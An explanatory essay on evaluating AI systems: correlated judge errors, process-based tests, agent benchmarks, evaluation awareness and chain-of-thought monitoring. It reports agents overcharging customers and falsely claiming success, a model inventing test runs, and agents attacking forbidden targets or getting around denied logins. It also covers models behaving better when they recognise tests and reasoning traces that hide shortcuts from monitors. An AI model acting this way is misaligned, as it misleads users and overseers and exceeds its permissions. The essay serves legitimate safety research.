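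Developers often use language models to judge models' answers. This works badly if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

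Random choice is a low baseline. Question writers try to include tempting wrong options, so people would probably choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using their own measure, and question difficulty didn't seem to explain it.

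This distorts a judge's marks. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and would get 80 of 100 questions right. The model it marks gets 70 right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, or 60%. The judge accepts those nine wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, because its own answers to those five questions are wrong. It therefore gives the model a score of 70 + 9 − 5, or 74%, instead of 70%.

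Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models weaker than the judge, especially ones from the same company. Models stronger than the judge got scores that were too low. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with a reliable answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a judge from another company reduces the problem only if that judge also makes different mistakes.

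Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

Ten votes from these judges therefore measure an average about as precisely as 3.5 independent votes would. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

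Some of these shared "errors" could be mistakes in the reference answers. If 2% of those answers were wrong and all three judges got these cases right, about a quarter of each judge's recorded errors would come from these cases and be shared by all three. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the reference answers hardly affected the correlation for the ten small-model judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

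Even a different kind of automatic judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two commercial "decision models". The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or scoring conventions that the judges weren't given.

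A group of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding Hossain and colleagues' small models raised that to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. A developer therefore can't choose judges for their independence alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the whole group on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

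### The Process Turing Test

Researchers can also compare behaviour other than errors. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) propose a "Process Turing Test", meant to tell people from machines by how they do a task. They used 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology, and compared 97 people with 150 runs by AI agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

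One task was a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. People and agents did about equally well, but they clicked the pictures in different orders. In another, the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. Rmus and colleagues measured how often players stayed with a deck after winning, switched after losing and explored early on.

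For each task, they trained a program to distinguish people from agents using these features, then tested it on people and agents left out of the training data. They reported its success as AUC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the 13 tasks where they found no significant difference in scores, the average AUC was 0.88 with process features and 0.55 with scores alone. The process features therefore contained information that was not in the scores.

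Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people from machines. The comparison also favors process features, because the program usually got several of them but only one score. Some of these features are just more detailed scores. In a task about continuing sequences, for example, they include accuracy at each of five levels of difficulty. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the extra detail rather than from measuring the process.

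People and agents didn't always get the same instructions either. In one task, players turn over numbered tiles until they are ready to say which of two rows has the higher values. People were told that they would lose points for each tile they turned over. The prompt that Rmus and colleagues print for the agents doesn't mention this penalty, yet the number of tiles turned over was one of the features. Unless the agents could see the penalty on the screen, a difference in that number could come from the instructions rather than from how agents make decisions.

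### Centaur

Centaur, the model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, has the best claim to match people in detail. Binz and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B and wrote out each participant's session as text. At each step, Centaur receives the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then predicts the next choice. Richardson and colleagues note that, on tasks outside its training data, it also predicts choices better than models designed for those tasks. This makes it unlikely that Centaur only memorised its training data.

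Critics have tested whether Centaur follows instructions. Richardson and colleagues cite work by Liu and Ding, who removed the instructions from some tasks or made them misleading. Centaur often still fit the choices people had made under the original instructions, although a person told to do something different would have chosen differently. Richardson and colleagues also describe a test in which small changes in wording altered a task's meaning for people but not for the model.

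Centaur can predict choices well without instructions because earlier choices often predict later ones. If someone picks the same slot machine as last time in 80% of trials, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without any information about slot machines. A person could predict someone else's choices the same way, so good predictions without instructions aren't suspicious in themselves. It is more damaging if Centaur still predicts the original choices well when given misleading instructions, because that suggests it gives too little weight to what the instructions mean.

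Other critics object that prediction isn't explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that a good theory of the mind rules some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones. They argue that Centaur's method could fit that pattern just as easily if it appeared in the data. If so, the model's fit to real people does little to explain why they behave as they do.

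This objection applies more to the method than to the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions that new experiments can prove wrong. But even a long record of correct predictions wouldn't identify the mental steps behind a choice, which is what Orr and colleagues want from a theory.

They also say that Centaur's generality is an illusion, because it does only one task, predicting the next piece of text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) develops this by describing every Centaur experiment as the same loop, in which the model receives the text so far and adds the next response. This description is accurate, but it doesn't show that the generality is an illusion. Everything a person does in a laboratory could also be described as receiving sensations and moving muscles, and the person would still need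 different abilities for different experiments.

Centaur's developers, Binz and colleagues, partly answer these objections in their paper. They present a model that can predict behaviour in any domain as a step towards a unified theory, not as the finished theory. They also report that Centaur's internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after fine-tuning, although nothing in its training rewarded this. According to Orr and colleagues, the developers called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 preprint, but made the claim much more cautiously in the 2025 *Nature* paper.

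Da Pelo and colleagues weaken both the behavioural and the brain evidence. They gave other language models a description of the "two-step task", a standard test of how people learn from rewards, without fine-tuning the models on people's choices. Some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Models without the fine-tuning also showed high similarity to brain activity. If different systems can match people this closely, the match can't show that Centaur has a specially human mechanism.

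Process features give Centaur some support. Rmus and colleagues measured how far each model's features were from people's on three tasks that Centaur could take as text. Centaur's average distance was 0.44 standard deviations, while those of the three leading models ranged from 1.07 to 1.65. Learning to predict human choices had therefore brought Centaur's behaviour closer to people's in ways that the total score doesn't capture.

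### Training for the process

A process feature such as the rate of switching after a loss is also an output of the system, so developers can train a model to match it. Rmus and colleagues did this with five models on the same three tasks. In one version, they trained the models only to imitate people's individual choices. In the other, they added a penalty whenever the models' process features differed from the human averages.

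For example, suppose a model playing the Iowa Gambling Task has just chosen deck C, and now gives decks A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. It has a 0.30 chance of repeating its last choice and a 0.75 chance of choosing one of the two safer decks, C and D. The training procedure averages these two probabilities over the game, compares the averages with people's, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

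The table shows the average distance from people, and how often a program trained to detect AI models mistook the model for a person.

| Model | Distance, same tasks | Distance, new tasks | Mistaken for a person, same tasks | Mistaken for a person, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini and Claude | 1.07 to 1.65 | | 0% to 8% | |
| Centaur | 0.44 | | 44% | |
| Trained to imitate choices | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42% | 17% |
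| Trained on process features | 0.22 | 0.66 | 66% | 20% |

Training on the features roughly halved the distance on the same tasks. When Rmus and colleagues trained a model on one task and tested it on another, the distance was 0.66, no better than for models that had only imitated choices. Much of the advantage also disappeared within a task on features the researchers had left out of training. The distance there averaged about 0.36 over the five models, compared with 0.38 for imitation.

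The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched people most closely. Its distance from them fell to 0.06, well below that of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on far more human choices. The small model had only learned to produce the right averages, which gives little reason to think its mechanism was the most human-like.

An evaluator who uses finer measurements to identify a model's mechanism faces a regress. If scores are too easy to match, the evaluator can compare errors. Once developers train on errors, the evaluator can compare the order of choices, then response times, then mouse movements. At each step, a different mechanism could still produce the same results. Block's lookup machine, for example, could store a delay and a mouse movement with every reply. Developers can train a model's written reasoning in the same way.

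Process features are still useful despite the regress, because matching each new feature takes work and the match may not carry over to other tasks. Evaluators can exploit this by keeping some features secret and changing the tasks. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically. If a model still behaved like a person across many such tasks, the evaluator would have good reason to expect human-like behaviour on the next one, but weaker reason to think that the human mechanism produced it.

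## Agent tasks and safety tests

Many AI agents now do whole tasks, such as changing an airline booking, and their benchmarks usually score only the end state. In τ-bench, a widely used example, an agent handles requests from a customer simulated by another model. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's records. After the conversation, a program mainly checks whether the database matches the state the designers expected.

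If a human clerk had made the same booking, a manager would presume that the clerk had looked up the fare, quoted it correctly and waited for the customer to agree. This is a reasonable inference because clerks learn the whole procedure and customers complain about misquoted fares. To infer the same about an agent, we have to assume that there is hardly any other way to arrive at the correct booking.

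*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested this premise on three models from 2025 and checked the conversations for four kinds of consistency.

| What they compared | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Policy and action | The system rejected a customer's travel certificate, so the agent put the refund on a gift card without asking |
| Policy and statement | The agent described a 48-hour free cancellation period that wasn't in the policy |
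| Data and statement | The agent gave 5 p.m. as the departure time of a flight that left at 11 p.m. |
| Claimed and executed action | The customer agreed to a transfer to a human, but the agent never made the transfer |

They also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. A "corrupt success" is a task that the benchmark counts as completed even though the agent failed at least one of these six checks. Corrupt successes made up 27% of GPT-5's recorded successes and up to 78% of Mistral Large 3's.

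| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violations | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

A shop choosing between Kimi and Mistral on the usual score would pick Mistral, although Kimi completed more retail tasks without a violation.

### One airline booking

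In one task, a customer called Omar Rossi asked Mistral to change a basic-economy ticket for a flight from Newark to Chicago. He wanted to upgrade it to economy, add three bags and replace another passenger's name with his own.

1. Mistral looked up the booking, which showed a payment of $161.
2. Without looking up any economy fares, it told Rossi that he had paid $131, that the new price would be about $200 and that the difference was $69.
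3. Rossi agreed to pay $69 from his gift card.
4. Mistral upgraded the ticket. The new fare was $340, and the system took $209 from the gift card.
5. Mistral added the bags and changed the name, with Rossi's agreement.

The database now matched the expected one, so Mistral got full marks. The program could not detect the problem because the database contained the charge but not the quote.

In Cao and colleagues' transcript, Mistral reported the $209 charge after making it, and the simulated customer moved on to his bags. This conflicts with their statement that Rossi left believing he had paid $69. They also say that Mistral invented the $131, but the system itself seems to have used that figure as the old fare, since $340 − $209 is $131. The other $30 may have paid for an extra such as insurance. Mistral still committed the main violation, because it charged Rossi three times the amount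 he had agreed to.

### How far to trust the count

GPT-5 judged all the conversations, including its own, and scored best. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95% of them, so GPT-5 flagged few conversations wrongly. But this review couldn't reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed. If GPT-5 as a judge misses the kinds of mistake it makes as an agent, its own 27% is too low. The evidence that violations are common is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-5 performs best.

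The benchmark has flaws too. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow her to cancel. The designers expected the agent to refuse and leave the database unchanged. GPT-5 refused, then offered to book her a new flight, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking. It passed only because the conversation ended there, since a new booking would have changed the database. The judge then marked it down for not making the booking.

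The same quirk helped Mistral pass a task in which it had offered three passengers business class for $1,197, the price for one. The customer accepted and the conversation ended with the booking unchanged, as the designers had expected, though a real customer would not have learned this until check-in.

Some of these problems come from a narrow outcome measure. Going to the airport six hours early is a bad outcome for a customer, and a program could catch the mistake by comparing the stated departure time with the real one. The study also counts every violation equally, so a wrong statement about baggage cancels a success just as an unauthorised charge does. It included no human clerks, so it doesn't show how often clerks who get the booking right break a rule in the process.

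### False reports of success

Agents also report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, including 1,730 failures. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with the agent claiming success. Such false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline conversations.

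The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen is a reasoning model, but its traces tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. The customer's ability to check may have discouraged false claims, but telecom tasks also differ from the rest in other ways.

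Advani's program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, so it could have counted an agent that truthfully reported a cancellation the policy didn't allow. Advani checked 200 cases by hand and found 91.5% of the labels correct.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this problem because some of its coding agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out two agent designs that always record success, so the figure doesn't describe agents in general.

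Language models were poor at detecting the false reports. Advani tried five as judges, with several prompts, and none had an AUC above 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job, and giving them a full description of the task's requirements didn't help. A simple program trained on word frequencies had an AUC of about 0.83. If a company could review only a tenth of its conversations, choosing them with that program would catch 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% for the best judge. GPT-5 wasn't one of the five judges, but the result is a reason to suspect that it also missed violations in the τ-bench study.

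Newer models seem to make fewer false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on coding tasks chosen to elicit this behavior.

Some false reports may be dishonest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a session in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. Researchers used another model to translate its internal activity into words, and the translation described the runs as invented. The translation could be wrong, but if it is right, the model had the correct information when it gave the false report.

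### Four explanations of a clean safety record

In a safety test, the outcome is whether the model behaves well. Testers give it a chance to do something harmful or forbidden, such as getting around a security control to finish a task, and count how often it does.

Suppose Ben's teacher leaves the answer sheet on her desk and steps out, and Ben doesn't look at it. He may be honest, he may be unable to read it from his seat, or he may suspect a trap. The teacher may also have punished him last week for looking at a sheet on the same desk. A model's good behavior in a safety test has the same possible explanations, and they predict different behavior in real use.

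| Explanation | Expected conduct in real use |
|---|---|
| The model aims to avoid this kind of harm | Good, even in situations unlike the test |
| It lacks the ability to do the harm | Good until it gains skill, better tools or more attempts |
| It recognises the test | Worse when nothing suggests a test |
| Its training included similar tests | Good in similar situations, uncertain in others |

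More than one explanation may be true. The third can greatly change the test results. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it treats the situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 3%. If its successor recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.25%, although both models break the rule equally often in real use.

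But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or behave worse because it recognises the test. In some of the cases that Anthropic's researchers examined with the translation method, the model seemed to believe that its environment was fake and its task was a test, but it took the unauthorised action anyway. It might have been more careful if it had believed the setting was real.

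Training on similar tests is hardest to rule out when the tests are public. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog mentions substantial progress on the company's original tests of whether a model would blackmail someone. It also describes newer cases where agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled transcripts. A good result on the blackmail tests gives little assurance that a model will avoid these other kinds of misconduct.

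### How often models recognise tests

Models have recognised safety tests since at least early 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify such tests and, often, their precise purpose. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of its tests of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Willison (2025) reports that the company didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind, because its responses often included statements that it was in a test.

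Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test in which a simulated pharmacy was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be, and decided to alert someone without intervening itself. That may have been the right decision, but the test can't show whether the model would have made it in a real pharmacy.

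Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced such suspicions in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra voiced them in 50.6%. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that because Astra suspected a test so often, its low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention another outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

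Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and had Astra and Sol each redo the last part. Astra said it was being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had said it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so these statements don't explain Astra's better record.

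A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues used a probe to check whether six open-weight models distinguish being tested from talking to a real user. In at least one layer of every model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real conversations clearly better than chance. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of recognition. The probe may partly have picked up differences in style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. If so, its results may overstate how often the models recognised the tests.

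One case from the Mythos 5.1 tests is easier to interpret. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become very dependent on it. It refused to make the user's major decisions and kept recommending friends, family and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but translations of the model's internal activity described the conversation as a graded exercise. The possibility of a test appeared in the model's reasoning only much later. The model behaved well, but testers who read only the text would have overestimated how natural the situation seemed to it.

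In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests more often but mention this less in their output. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, from a different line of models, mentioned recognising tests significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour.

### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic has tested those effects by changing models' internal activity. In Mythos 5, researchers identified three directions associated with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. They weakened each direction slightly while the model went through simulated scenarios, and compared its behavior with the unaltered model's. As a control, they did the same with five unrelated directions, such as one for the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

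Weakening the test-related directions modestly increased several kinds of misconduct, as it had in earlier models. Recognizing a test therefore probably improves the model's behavior somewhat but doesn't account for most of its good behavior.

However, the experiment may have underestimated the effect. Anthropic also measured recognition with probes, by translating internal activity into words, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test. The three measures correlated only weakly, so there may be several kinds of recognition, and weakening one could leave the others intact. The intervention could also have changed something other than recognition, since one of the directions seems to affect how friendly and conversational the model is.

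Anthropic ran a related experiment on coding tasks from the model's training, where the model could expect a grader to score its work. Weakening the model's awareness of the grader lowered its score. This mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little apparent effect on how it solved the problems.

Making tests more realistic may only partly prevent models from recognizing them as tests. Scenarios based on real coding sessions produced the least recognition in Mythos 5, but two of the three measures were still higher than in real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition in open-weight models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. One of Anthropic's scenarios asks a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, which would seem suspicious however realistic the details were.

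Anthropic points out that a real request of this kind might also look like a test. If so, the model's conduct in the test could be a fair guide to its conduct in a real emergency. But nobody has enough records of comparable real situations to check this.

### Explaining one clean result

OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. According to METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored. OpenAI then built a test with very hard security problems and an easier target that the agents had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

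Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Reaching the forbidden target was about as hard as some of the benchmark's easier problems, and Astra is better at such work than Sol. Astra also solved 1.3% of the very hard problems legitimately.

Training is a more plausible explanation. Although OpenAI didn't train Astra on traps of this kind, it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and some of that learning seems to have carried over to new situations. In another test, which OpenAI built after training Astra, models met a barrier such as a denied login. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

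Recognizing the test may also have helped the models. Both reasoned about how they were being graded much more often in the security test than in the replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose, while Sol's was also about the trap itself. OpenAI says results from tests with this kind of reasoning deserve the same caution as results from tests a model saw in training.

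A test by the UK's AI Security Institute makes it hard to believe that Astra simply aims to stay within its limits. The institute simulated difficult security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500.

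Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If it attacked only when it had concluded that it was in a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. The institute hasn't yet established whether this was the case. The institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their limits.

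## Written reasoning and internal measurements as tools of oversight

An overseer can't tell from the number of times Astra attacked outside targets whether it thought the targets were real. To find out, the overseer needs evidence of how the model came to act, which could come from the text it writes before acting or from measurements of its internal activity.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), several models made the same mistake of departing from a source document that their task required them to follow, but their written reasoning differed. In its reasoning traces, Claude usually argued that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure without ever mentioning that it was departing from it. A developer might correct Claude by telling it to report even sources it distrusts, but that instruction might do nothing for GPT-4o. This inference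 assumes that the traces reflect what produced the outputs, which researchers have to test.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't check a trace against the real causes of an answer, because they don't know them. The hint test gets round this by supplying one of the causes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used it on 12 open-weight reasoning models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks B.
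2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now picks D, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose traces acknowledge the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's study, rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, perhaps partly because the hints were more explicit.

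The rates also depended on the kind of hint and on the judge. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. A second method searched the traces for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, then sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
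| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A trace might mention the professor's opinion and then reach D by an argument that doesn't rely on it. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet, which had to judge whether the trace depended on the hint, might not. The models' ranking also changes with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%, and first with the other method, at 98.9%. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, though they are good evidence that traces often omit something that influenced the answer.

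Some reasoning traces may not mention the hint because it didn't influence the answer. A model can switch to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, and the test still counts it as influenced. When the hint referred to an earlier conversation, only 650 of 5,976 answers switched to the hinted option. If 2% of the 5,976 would have switched anyway, they would make up about 120 of the 650. Excluding them would raise Sonnet's acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 44%, assuming none of those traces mentioned the hint.

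The traces still mentioned the hint much more often than the final answers did, at about 87.5% versus 28.6% by a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so someone who read only its answers would not have learned of the hints.

### Why an incomplete trace can still help

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't make a trace unfaithful, because nobody should expect a step-by-step text to record everything a network computes. That is a fair point about explanation in general, but in a hint test, the omitted hint is the one thing known to have changed the answer, and an overseer would want to know about it.

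Monitoring requires less than explanation, because the overseer needs only enough information to notice misconduct. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task to get a high score, such as by making broken code pass its tests. It used GPT-4o to read the reasoning traces of o3-mini, a stronger model. Reading traces could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o's success is encouraging, because overseers of the strongest model will have to rely on weaker ones if they don't trust it to monitor itself.

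The best argument for monitoring written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. A comment on Anthropic's hint study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, points out that following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it silently. Working out how to deceive its developers over many steps would take much more. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation before each token, so for a long chain of steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Similarly, a person might multiply 13 × 14 in their head but need paper for 1,347 × 2,816, and the paper would then show much of the work.

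Two kinds of experiment support this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini and checked whether the answer changed. Removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead took a trace that had led to a correct answer, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

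| Questions given to Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of planted error differed between school mathematics and the other questions, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a set of harder arithmetic problems. The model then went wrong 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

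Jia and Mu's experiment supports the idea that written steps constrain the answer more when the model finds the task hard, at least in the small models they tested. But their conclusion that traces carry no signal on easy tasks goes too far. Anna would still reach the right answer if she noticed that someone had changed a digit in her working, and that wouldn't make her working meaningless. A trace can also reveal something useful, such as the professor's opinion, even if the model would have given the same answer without writing anything.

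### The case against relying on traces

A model may need its written reasoning trace to reach an answer and still leave out the most important influence on that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that changing a trace can change the answer even when the trace omits part of the prompt that also shaped it. For example, a coding agent might need to write out its plan for a program but not mention that it chose the plan because a comment in the files revealed what the grader checks.

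Written reasoning may also not play the role a reader supposes. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models were trained to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly. According to Anthropic's summary of its study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, models trained on tasks with exploitable flaws learned to exploit them, but in most cases almost never mentioned doing so. These exploits were simple, so the results don't refute the argument about hard tasks, but they do show that a monitor can miss misconduct that needs no planning.

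That argument may also weaken as model designs change. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that Astra would use "recurrent depth". This technique lets a network pass its activity through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so it can do more steps without writing anything down.

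OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which calls the monitoring of reasoning traces promising but possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

A trace that describes cheating is a good reason to investigate, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence of good conduct. Researchers often rely on traces more than this justifies. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built traces into their models or data also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The estimate for medical papers was 16 of 42.

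### An accident at Google

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even when nobody intends it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

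Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, so an overseer who tracked only those terms would have thought the problem had more than halved while it was growing.

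This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than training in general, but two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

A calculation shows why a penalty on the text can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and earns 1 point, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and so earns 0.4 on average. If the developers subtract 0.8 points whenever the trace mentions a shortcut, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but a silent one still earns 1. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so it favours silent shortcuts even if the model has no intention to deceive.

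Before the penalty, a trace was useful to a monitor because the model gained nothing by leaving shortcuts out of it. The penalty gave the model a reason to omit them, which made the trace less useful, much as Page's proxes would lose their value if students knew his formula. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI had found that rewarding models for satisfying a monitor made them more capable and better behaved when the training was light, but that they learned to hide their intentions when it was heavier.

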